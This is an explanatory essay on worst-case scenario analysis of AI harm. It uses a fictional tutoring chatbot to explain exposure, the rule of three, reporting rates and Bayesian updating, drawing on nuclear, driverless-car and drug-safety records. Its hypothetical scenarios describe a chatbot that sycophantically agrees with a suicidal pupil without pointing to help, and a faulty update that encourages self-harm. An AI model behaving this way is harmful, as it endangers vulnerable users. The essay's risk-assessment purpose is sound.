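# Worst-case scenario analysis in assessing the harm potential of AI systems

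## What worst-case scenario analysis is

Worst-case scenario analysis judges a technology by the most serious harm it could realistically do. The analyst picks something that could go wrong with the system, traces step by step how it might lead to injury or loss, and keeps the most serious outcome for which every step is plausible. The method grew out of the nuclear industry of the 1950s, and aviation, finance and cybersecurity have their own versions. It is newer in AI, where Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe risk modelling as still in its infancy. Even so, the European Union already asks companies to do it in its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

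Most people instead judge products by their record. If a product has been on sale for a while and nobody has complained, they assume it is probably fine. This works well enough for many household goods, but with an AI system, judging by the record and analyzing the worst case can lead to different conclusions, as a fictional product illustrates.

Suppose a company offers a tutoring chatbot that uses a language model (software that learns from large amounts of text how to write) to answer pupils' questions. In six months, 200,000 teenagers use it and no one complains. A reviewer must now decide how much scrutiny the product needs, and whether they can class it as low-harm.

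### The basic terms

A few terms carry the method, and each has a plain counterpart in the chatbot. The rates in the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the tutoring chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A property or state of a system that can lead to harm | The chatbot tends to agree with whatever a pupil proposes |
| Harm | Injury or loss to people, including psychological, financial and legal injury, or to society | A pupil falls ill on a crash diet that the chatbot encouraged |
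| Severity | How bad the harm is if it happens, counting how many people it affects | A hospital stay is worse than a failed test, and a hundred hospital stays are worse than one |
| Probability | How likely the harm is over a given amount of use | One such illness per million conversations |
| Risk | The severity of a harm combined with its probability | A grave illness once in a million conversations may matter more than a wrong answer once in fifty |
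| Exposure | The amount of use during which harm could have occurred, such as users, hours or miles | 200,000 users for half a year, or at most 100,000 user-years |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but by luck or intervention did not | The chatbot recommends a dangerous fast, and a parent happens to read the screen |
| Harm potential | The severity of the harm a system could plausibly do, before anyone considers its probability | The death of a pupil, if a realistic chain of events leads there |

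A hazard is necessary but not sufficient for an accident. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on systems that use machine learning, gives the example of a pavement delivery robot that goes too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. The robot can do this without hitting anyone, as long as nobody is in its way. The machinery standard ISO 12100, from which *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) takes its definition of safety, therefore includes a stage between hazard and harm called the hazardous situation, in which a person comes within the hazard's reach.

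For the chatbot, that middle link makes a large difference to exposure. Its habit of agreeing is present in every conversation, but is dangerous only when a pupil says something dangerous to agree with. If 300 of the 200,000 teenagers did so, the hazard was tested on only those 300 during the six months, and the other 199,700 add almost no evidence about it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses "hazard" more broadly. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) calls an event an AI incident if it led to harm and an AI hazard if it plausibly could have. Hazards therefore include both near misses and dangerous elements of a system's design or training. This suits an office that collects reports, but for analysis it helps to separate near misses from design flaws. A design flaw is present from the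 start, whereas a near miss happens once and someone has to notice it. A near miss also injures no one, so there is no victim to complain. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats near-miss reporting as a separate design question.

The harm potential of a text-based product depends heavily on how broadly "harm" is defined. If only physical injury by a machine counted, the tutor would be low-harm by definition. Perset and Aranda include psychological harm under injury to health and financial loss under harm to property. They grade incidents upwards to "serious" ones, which include deaths, and to disasters that may exceed a community's capacity to cope. They add that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026)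 observe that safety engineers now increasingly count some psychological harm as well as physical and environmental harm. They also mention sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a possible cause of such psychological harm.

In its simplest form, risk is probability multiplied by severity. Analysts seldom need exact figures, and rough classes are often enough. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) assesses a language model whose output encodes bias for or against particular groups. The severity is "critical", since incitement or discrimination could injure several people, and the likelihood is "occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten.

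Multiplying probability by severity stops being informative at the extremes. Jean Bourgeois, who headed the French subcommittee on reactor safety, remarked that a tiny probability times an enormous damage approaches the indeterminate form zero times infinity. Feakins and colleagues describe the same problem in AI, where even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe seems to make the severity term infinite. This is a good practical reason to state harm potential separately from risk, since a single product of two uncertain numbers doesn't show which of them the analyst had to guess.

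Harm potential also depends on the product in which a model is used, so a model on its own has no single fixed level of it. Khlaaf borrows from self-driving cars the idea of an operational design domain, a description of the conditions under which a system is supposed to work properly, and argues that without one, assessing a general-purpose model becomes intractable because it has too many possible applications. The same language model might be used in the tutor and in a tool for adult accountants, but teenagers would use only the tutor.

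### Three questions that people confuse

Assessing harm involves three separate questions: what harm people have reported, how bad the harm could be, and how likely it is. People can easily mistake an answer to the first for an answer to the other two.

Risk analysts ask three standard questions, which Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick set out in 1981: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Reports and complaints are evidence about likelihood, sometimes good evidence, but they are little help in identifying what could go wrong next. An essay-grading program that irritates thousands of pupils may draw many complaints and do hardly any damage, while the tutor might draw none and still be able to do something terrible. Even plentiful reports can leave the other questions open. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the use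 of AI for scams, blackmail and intimate imagery without consent well documented, but notes that systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are remains limited.

Feakins and colleagues raise a related objection to AI developers who present a model as safe to release because they could not find problems with it. They argue that aerospace engineers call an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its development, not because test planes have not crashed. The tutor's clean record, meaning a period of use with no reported harm, is weaker than the evidence they criticise, because those developers at least looked for problems. Still, a record of use is legitimate evidence in safety engineering. *Safety* lists safe behaviour in the field and a rigorous engineering process as the two usual grounds for confidence. But the field evidence it describes comes from trials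 with elaborate monitoring, which are often lengthy when dangerous situations are rare, and an inbox for complaints is a poor substitute for such trials.

A reviewer who shows that a chatbot could contribute to a death has shown how severe the harm could be, but not how likely it is. Touzet and colleagues hold that an assessment needs both scenarios and probabilities, because probabilities alone give an incomplete picture and scenarios alone don't help anyone weigh one danger against another.

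### The plausible worst case

In a typical session, a tutoring chatbot explains quadratic equations, makes a small mistake, and the pupil loses a mark. A reviewer who looks only at typical sessions will miss rare and grave events. Looking at the worst case imaginable doesn't help the reviewer decide which products need attention, because one can imagine a catastrophe for any product, such as the chatbot taking over the school's network and then the power grid.

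The plausible worst case lies between them. A scenario is a step-by-step account of how a hazard leads to a particular harm, and the plausible worst case is the most severe scenario whose every step could realistically happen. For the tutor, it might begin with a fifteen-year-old who uses the chatbot for homework and starts confiding in it at night. The pupil writes about wanting to die. The chatbot responds warmly, agrees that things look hopeless, and does not point to an adult or a helpline. Nobody else sees the exchange, and the pupil attempts suicide. No step requires a new invention or a conspiracy. A proper scenario needs more care than this sketch, and much depends on what counts as realistic, which nuclear engineers argued about for two decades.

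### The nuclear origin

They called the plausible worst case the "maximum credible accident". A designer listed the events that could credibly start a major release of radiation and gave the plant safety features to cope with each. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that loss of outside electric power counted as credible, while a meteor strike was possible but did not count. Under the Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962), an applicant assumed a release at least as hazardous as that from any credible accident, generally with a substantial part of the core melted, and drew a boundary at which a person standing for two hours would receive no more than 25 rem of radiation to the whole body. The physicist David Okrent, a member of the commission's safety committee, described a test of credibility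 based on the number of failures required. An accident that a single failure could cause was generally credible, and one that needed more than three or four independent failures at once might not be. Clifford Beck, who led the work on the site rules, had admitted in a 1959 speech that an objective definition of "credible" was "inherently impossible" (quoted in Goumri, 2022, *Making the accident hypothetical*). The commission acknowledged in the 1962 rule that worse accidents were conceivable, and partly for that reason it added a minimum distance from towns of more than about 25,000 people.

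The method still lacked probabilities. WASH-740, a 1957 study from Brookhaven National Laboratory, estimated that an extreme accident would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, but the commission could say only that the chance was "exceedingly low". *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts attempts in the 1960s to estimate that chance, which ranged from an upper bound of one major accident in 500 years of reactor operation to one in ten quadrillion. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed replacing the fixed list of accidents with a whole spectrum, each with its own probability and consequences. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attempted this in WASH-1400, published in 1975. The team broke accidents down into chains of failures, estimated the probability of each link, and combined them.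 According to Goumri, the most likely routes to a melted core turned out to involve several failures together, the kind that engineers had dismissed as incredible, and Bartel reports that small leaks of coolant mattered more than people had thought. A review committee praised the method in 1978 but found that the team had understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a small loss of coolant that operators misread partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

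### What "low-harm" would have to mean

The chatbot's reviewer also has to decide which scenarios are plausible and how to find their probability. Finding a probability is harder here than it was for Rasmussen. Pumps and valves fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, but Khlaaf points out that software fails systematically because of how people designed it, and that methods that assume parts fail at random do not carry over to AI. Touzet and colleagues also note that data are scarce, but they still want estimates, with the uncertainty stated openly.

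Before looking for a number, though, the reviewer has to decide what "low-harm" means. It could mean low harm potential, so that nobody suffers much even when things go badly wrong. A spelling checker might qualify in that sense, but the tutor cannot, because the scenario above remains possible even after six months without reported incidents. The label could also mean low risk, so that grave harm is possible but improbable enough to accept. The clean record is some evidence of low risk. How strong that evidence is depends on the exposure and on the reporting rate, which is the share of harmful events that reach the body counting complaints or incidents.

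Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people open to serious harm. The reviewer faces a smaller version of this dilemma. Too strict a class could take a useful tutor away from pupils who rely on it, and too lenient a class could leave the dangerous conversations unexamined.

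Several kinds of evidence help answer the question. Statistical theory gives an upper limit on the rate of harm, based on how long a system has run without any recorded harm. Reporting data from other fields indicate how many harmful events are ever noticed. Case records describe products that seemed safe at first but later did harm, and alarming forecasts that didn't come true. Analysts use structured methods to produce the scenarios, researchers run experiments to provoke a system's worst behaviour, and experts estimate probabilities that can't be measured directly. Product safety authorities, courts and AI regulators have also had to rule on products whose records were short or showed no harm, and their decisions are evidence of what a careful reviewer may accept.

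## What the absence of complaints can show statistically

A record with no complaints sets an upper limit on how often a product can be doing harm. A reviewer can calculate that limit with simple arithmetic for the tutoring chatbot, which has 200,000 users and no complaints.

### The rule of three

Suppose the chatbot harms each user independently with the same small probability p, and every harmed user complains. A single user then escapes harm with probability 1 − p, and all n users escape it with probability (1 − p)^n.

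By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p under which so clean a record would turn up less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the 95% upper bound, and it solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The chatbot's bound is therefore 3/200,000, or about one user in 67,000. At that rate, a group of 200,000 users would contain three harmed users on average, and about one such group in twenty would contain none by chance. So even if every harmed user complains, an absence of complaints is compatible with a harm rate of up to 3 in 200,000.

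The rule is popular in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for groups of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who read about operations with a complication rate of zero or who had not yet had a disaster of their own. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out only a death rate above 3%. The number three comes from the convention of using 95% confidence, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. For 99% confidence the three becomes about 4.6, and for 50% it becomes 0.7.

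### Adding the reporting rate

Few companies hear from everyone their product harms. If a harmed user complains with probability r, the reporting rate, then each user produces a complaint with probability p × r. Putting p × r in place of p gives

p ≈ 3/(n × r)

The reporting rate shrinks the sample. At a rate of 6%, silence from 200,000 users is worth as much as a check on 12,000 users that found no harm, and at 1% it is worth a check on 2,000. The bound on the harm rate rises to one user in 4,000 in the first case and one in 667 in the second. Among 200,000 teenagers, that means up to 50 or up to 300 harmed users without a single complaint. (These two rates are trial values here; the next section turns to measured ones.)

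The absence of complaints is compatible with as many as 3/r harmed users, where r is the reporting rate, regardless of the total number of users. If the tutor grew to two million users and still drew no complaints at a 1% reporting rate, the upper bound on the rate of harm would fall tenfold, but 300 teenagers could still have been harmed.

*Missing data as data* makes a similar point with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents truthfully report that they had no burglary, burglary there is at least rare. If only 10% report this and the rest stay silent, the evidence is much weaker. An inbox without complaints is even weaker evidence, because none of the chatbot's users have told the company that they are fine.

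*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical studies, recommends asking two questions whenever a study reports zero adverse events: how thorough were the methods for detecting them, and how many patients did the study follow, for how long? Drug regulators take the first question seriously. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, when a side effect comes to light only after a medicine goes on sale, regulatory guidance explicitly advises against estimating its frequency by dividing the number of reports by the number of people taking the drug. The guidance favours applying the rule of three to the patients who were studied. It thus gives more weight to a small group that researchers monitored than to a much larger group that nobody monitored. As a result, some side effects look more common than they are.

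### How far silence should change a reviewer's mind

A reviewer who is willing to state a starting probability can use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable it is that the chatbot is harmful, which an upper bound doesn't show. The rule weights each hypothesis by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true.

Take two hypotheses, that the chatbot is harmless and that it harms one user in 10,000, and give each a 50% chance. The steps at a reporting rate of 6% are:

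1. If the chatbot is harmful, it will have harmed about 200,000/10,000 = 20 users.
2. Those 20 users produce 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 complaints on average.
3. When the average is 1.2, the probability of no complaints at all is e^(−1.2), or about 0.30.
4. If the chatbot is harmless, silence is certain, so its probability is 1.
5. The harmful hypothesis now has a probability of 0.30/(0.30 + 1), or about 23%.

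At a reporting rate of 1%, the expected number of complaints falls to 0.2 and the probability of receiving none rises to 0.82. The probability of the harmful hypothesis is then 0.82/1.82, or about 45%, so six months without a complaint have lowered the reviewer's estimate by only five percentage points.

| Reporting rate | Equivalent number of checked users | Upper bound on harm rate | Harmed users compatible with silence | Chance of silence if 1 in 10,000 comes to harm | Probability of the harmful hypothesis after silence |
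|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 3 | 2 in a billion | Practically zero |
| 6% | 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 50 | 30% | 23% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 1 in 667 | 300 | 82% | 45% |

The result also depends on the starting probability. If the reporting rate is 6% and no complaints arrive, a reviewer who first thought the chatbot 90% likely to be harmful, perhaps because similar products had hurt pupils, would still think it 73% likely. A reviewer who started at 10% would drop to 3%.

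Some analysts try to avoid this choice with a "noninformative" prior, a starting distribution meant to favour no answer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on estimating the chance of events that have not happened yet, argues that different noninformative priors can lead to conflicting conclusions. For example, if every harm is reported, a uniform prior puts the chatbot's average harm rate at about one in 200,000, while the Jeffreys prior, also a common choice, puts it at about one in 400,000. The paper recommends basing the prior on real knowledge instead.

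It also warns that using 95% upper bounds out of caution can lead to worse decisions, and says it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose a school must choose between the new tutor and an older rival known to harm one pupil in 100,000. The new tutor's average estimated rate of harm is lower than the rival's under either prior, but its upper bound is higher, at one in 67,000. A school that compared this bound with the rival's known rate might pick the more dangerous product.

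### Where AI products break the assumptions

Both calculations treat the 200,000 users as equal and independent tests of the product that pupils will use next year, an assumption that rarely holds for AI products.

The count n should include only users who were exposed to the hazard, perhaps 300 of the teenagers in the chatbot's case. If every harmed user complains, the upper bound on the harm rate among these 300 is 1%. The bound rises to 17% if only 6% of harmed users complain, and to 100% if only 1% do. In that last case, the chatbot could have harmed all 300 teenagers and still had about a 5% chance of receiving no complaints.

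Companies also change their models. If the tutor's maker replaced the underlying model after five months, the current version has only a one-month record. Assuming even use, the upper bound on its harm rate per conversation is six times the bound calculated from the full six months. The old record is still relevant if the two versions behave alike, but someone has to show that with other evidence.

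The users also change. Early adopters may be keen pupils with attentive parents, and later ones may be lonelier or younger. People who want to misuse a product may arrive only once it is well known, and they learn from each other which tricks work. A record of ordinary use is very little evidence of how the system would respond to such people.

Finally, one fault can affect many people at once. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that on 31 March 2026 at least 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure". By then Apollo Go's cars had covered more than 190 million kilometres without a safety driver. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), police recorded no injuries, but the Wuhan service stayed shut for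 four months, and when it partly reopened in August the company had still not published the cause.

A hundred cars that failed independently would almost never stop on the same evening. For a shared fault, the sample size is the number of separate occasions on which the fault could have struck, such as software updates, rather than the number of kilometres driven. If the tutor has had six monthly updates and none went badly wrong, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of bad updates is 39%, and having 200,000 users does not change that figure.

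### Rare and severe events

Shared faults are one reason a rare event can account for most of a product's expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one pupil in 1,000 learns a wrong method from the tutor and needs an extra lesson for $50. Over six months that happens to 200 pupils and costs $10,000. Suppose also that in any half-year there is a 1% chance of a faulty update that would make the chatbot encourage vulnerable pupils to hurt themselves, injuring 100 of them at a cost of $500,000 each. The expected loss from the update is 1% of $50 million, or $500,000, which is 98% of the total expected harm.

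Yet there is a 99% chance that it won't appear in a six-month record, and still an 82% chance that it won't appear after ten years. Better reporting doesn't help, since there is nothing to report until it happens. A reviewer who initially thinks the tutor is 50% likely to have this weakness should still put the probability at 49.7% after six months without complaints.

Small tests before release miss rare behaviour for the same reason. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A query that produced a harmless answer once might produce a harmful one if someone asked it a thousand times. To learn more from a test in which nothing goes wrong, the researchers estimated each query's probability of producing a harmful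 answer instead of recording a pass or fail. The highest probabilities grew in a regular way as the number of queries increased. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it.

When the method used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. For the single worst query, its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from average behaviour. A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the results are sensitive to which queries are in the test. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble those in real use, so it can correct for the small size of a test but can't anticipate a new kind of user. Even so, it gives a developer far more warning than a count of zero failures would.

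### The driverless-car record

Driverless cars probably provide the best safety data of any AI product for drawing statistical conclusions, because miles are easy to count and crashes are hard to hide. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles such cars would need to drive to demonstrate their safety. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This figure again comes from the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the 50% confidence that the car industry sometimes accepts for components, about 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

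That was the minimum, and it assumed that the fleet never killed anyone. To estimate a death rate near the human level to within 20%, a fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles and record 96 deaths. To show that it was 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it would need to drive 11 billion miles. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not simply "drive their way to safety". They were more hopeful about more common harms, since 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to match the human rate of reported injuries.

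A decade later, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, has almost reached the 275 million. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But people have died in crashes involving its cars. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). In August 2026, after the period the published figures cover, a man in Dallas died when a car struck him and threw him against a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Neither account suggests that the Waymo started the chain of events, but comparisons with human drivers normally count crashes regardless of fault. A single death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and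 a second raises it to about 580 million. Waymo says it has not driven enough to test its effect on deaths alone.

For less extreme harms the evidence is much stronger. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
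| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The top row implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even with so small a count, luck alone could hardly explain the gap, because the 95% interval around a count of three extends only to about nine.

Waymo's crashes are also reported at an unusually high rate. A federal order requires the company to report every crash with an alleged injury, and its cars' sensors record the collisions. About 32% of injury crashes among human drivers are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human benchmark for injuries to account for this. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything understates the advantage of its cars.

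These figures come from the company itself, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers had. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

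More miles of the same kind would not fill some gaps in the record. Waymo pools data from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few miles for each. The comparison covers surface streets in cities without much snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped. Crash statistics also don't distinguish near misses from uneventful trips. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote human assistant to check whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported that nobody was hurt, but the school district had recorded several such incidents since the start of the school year.

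Waymo, too, has sometimes acted without waiting for harm. In May 2026 it paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data showed no such incidents in Phoenix.

Other companies' records are harder to use. Zoox and most other American operators do not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate how often their cars crash. Apollo Go had driven more than 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) with nobody at the wheel by mid-2026, but Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that the Chinese government releases no crash data. It also quotes the Berkeley engineer Steven Shladover, who says that censors remove posts about driverless cars having problems. Without knowing what share of crashes is reported, an outsider cannot use those miles to calculate an upper bound on harm.

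### When silence is strong evidence

An absence of complaints is strong evidence of low risk when exposure to the hazard is large, harms are usually reported, and future use will resemble past use. Waymo's injury record meets these conditions fairly well on the roads it already serves. Courts look for similar conditions before they accept a manufacturer's clean record as evidence, as a later section describes.

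The tutor's maker could meet some of them. To rule out harm to one user in 10,000, it needs n × r to reach 30,000, which means a reporting rate of 15% with 200,000 users. If too few pupils complain on their own, the company could contact 30,000 of them at random and ask, although it would have to reach those who had stopped using the product and get truthful answers about painful subjects. Trained staff could also review a sample of the 300 dangerous conversations, which matter most, with suitable privacy protections, and look for harmful replies without waiting for an injury. The company would need to repeat at least part of this work after each major update.

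Even with perfect reporting, the company has too few users to rule out rarer harms. To rule out a rate of one death per million users, it would need to see no deaths among three million users, fifteen times as many as it has.

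## How much harm goes unreported

The limits calculated for the tutoring chatbot depend on its reporting rate, which the company can't learn from the reports it receives. Someone has to count the harmful events in another way and then check how many of them were also reported. Medical researchers have done this many times for drug side effects, and they usually find that most cases never reached the authorities. AI has no comparable set of measurements, so a reviewer has to reason from medicine and from indirect evidence.

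### Measured rates in medicine

Drug regulators run systems through which doctors, and now often patients, can report suspected reactions. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries to estimate how many reactions these systems miss. In each study, researchers searched intensively for reactions and checked how many of those they found had also been reported to the system. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, which means the system had received 6 of every 100 reactions the researchers found. The middle half of the studies had rates between 82% and 98%.

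The typical reporting rate was therefore 6%, with a usual range of 2% to 18%. For the tutor, the typical rate gives the limit of 50 harmed pupils worked out earlier, and the usual range gives limits from 17 to 150.

The evidence is mixed on whether doctors report serious reactions more reliably than others. Among studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospital studies, it was 95% even for serious reactions.

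Estimates of how much harm goes unreported can depend heavily on how cases are counted. *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions* (Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues, 2004) examined Canadian reports of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a rare and life-threatening reaction, usually to a drug, that destroys large areas of skin. Canada's monitoring programme received 25 reports of it between 1995 and 2000. Over the same period, 14 burn centres admitted 250 patients with the condition, which gives a reporting rate of 10%. Hospital discharge records listed 4,349 cases under a broader diagnostic code, and the researchers estimated that 15.5% of these, or 674, were toxic epidermal necrolysis, which gives a reporting rate of 4%. The 10% is probably too high, because some patients never reach a burn centre, and the 4% depends on the accuracy of the 15.5% estimate.

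Reporting rates also differ greatly between types of harm. Barrow, Waller and Wise compared British reports of twenty kinds of drug reaction with hospital statistics in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (2006). The number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital cases. A figure above 100% means that the hospital statistics missed cases too. For fatal reactions, the range was 7% to 168%, and under-reporting appeared less severe.

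Some hospitals report far more than 6% of adverse drug reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes one Australian hospital where staff had reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions. It also cites a survey in which about three-quarters of doctors said one reason they don't report a reaction is that it is already well known, 71% that it is trivial, and 66% that they are unsure the drug caused it. The first two reasons make the 94% less alarming, because a regulator loses little by missing one more case of a familiar rash. The third is a worse problem for AI, because a doctor can stop a drug and see whether the rash fades, but it is much harder to tell whether a chatbot deepened someone's despair.

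The tutor relies on its users, not doctors, to report harm, so patients are the closest medical equivalent. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies of why patients don't report reactions. The most common reason, found in ten of the studies, was that patients did not recognise the reaction or did not know that they could report it. In six studies, patients assumed that only safe drugs reach the market. Patients supplied 9% of all reports in 2014. A 6% reporting rate therefore seems optimistic for a product used by teenagers, although a complaint button in an app is easier to use than a regulator's form.

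### Where AI incident databases get their cases

AI's closest equivalent to a drug-reaction register is a handful of public databases, chiefly the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC repository. They take most of their cases from the news and some from voluntary submissions. For a harm to appear in one, somebody must notice it and connect it with AI, and usually a journalist must then decide to report it.

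*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that incident databases capture only a fraction of AI harms and favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse ones. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that they over-represent large companies from the English-speaking world. A ChatGPT failure is therefore much more likely to appear than the same failure in a small company's AI tutor. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that technical incidents in which nobody dies are also less likely to make the news, and that a report can take months to enter a database.

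Public sources also leave out most of what an investigator would want to know. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the databases rarely contain a system's activity logs or its written reasoning, because companies regard these as sensitive. A reader may learn that a chatbot gave dangerous advice but not why.

One entry in an incident database also doesn't necessarily correspond to one injured person. The OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025) is a single entry, with a summary written by an AI system, that draws on a *Rolling Stone* feature and several Reddit posts about people who came to believe that ChatGPT was divine or had awakened them as prophets. Mengesha and colleagues had the same problem when they searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal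 thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but estimated that the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six of the twelve concerned individual people, three described safety tests in which researchers had provoked such replies, and three combined many cases, one of them using an OpenAI statement about numbers of users.

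### 1,331 incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the collection of incidents most relevant to the tutor. It contains 1,331 incidents from the three databases, 86% of them from the OECD monitor. Each incident had to involve AI materially, affect someone under 18, and be described in enough detail to classify. Two researchers independently assigned each incident a type of harm to the child, a type of harm to society and one main failure, then settled disagreements by discussion.

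The largest group, with 475 incidents, was harms to a child's dignity or identity. Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 of these, a third of the whole collection. Psychological harms followed with 409 incidents, including 79 cases of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. A much smaller group of 85 incidents consisted mostly of physical injuries and deaths.

In 779 incidents, the main failure was in how people had designed, deployed or governed the product around the model, for example by offering it to children in an unsuitable setting. Only 196 incidents were mainly due to the model malfunctioning. This suggests a reviewer who tests only the tutor's underlying model could miss most of what goes wrong. But the researchers treat the finding as provisional, because their agreement on failures before discussion was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.80 is the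 usual threshold for firm conclusions. When a news report didn't establish whether harm had occurred, they flagged a plausible worst case, but they also agreed only moderately about those flags.

Jiao and colleagues note that they counted reports of harm, not the harm itself. Their sources are more likely to cover events that are sudden, alarming or likely to end up in court. Dependence on a chatbot builds up in private and seldom produces a single reportable event, so they expect their counts to understate it. Their list of possible harms included desensitisation, but none of the 1,331 incidents fell under it, which does not show that AI desensitises no children. The sources are also mostly in English, none contains a child's own account, and one product can generate many entries.

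A reviewer can still use the collection to find scenarios. In 146 incidents, the main failure was that people relied too heavily on a system or that its design made it seem misleadingly human. A tutor that pupils confide in at night could fail in the same way. The collection can't show how often that happens, because nobody knows how many children used such products without harm, or were harmed without a news story about it.

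### A million conversations and 93 complaints

OpenAI has looked for signs of distress in ChatGPT users' conversations instead of waiting for complaints. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups partly overlap.

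Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* puts ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025 at about 700 million, so the two percentages come to roughly one million and half a million people a week. Through a public records request, Gizmodo also obtained the 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had received over about a year. They ranged from subscriptions that were hard to cancel to a puppy that fell ill after its owner followed feeding instructions. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* later counted about 200 complaints against several AI companies combined.

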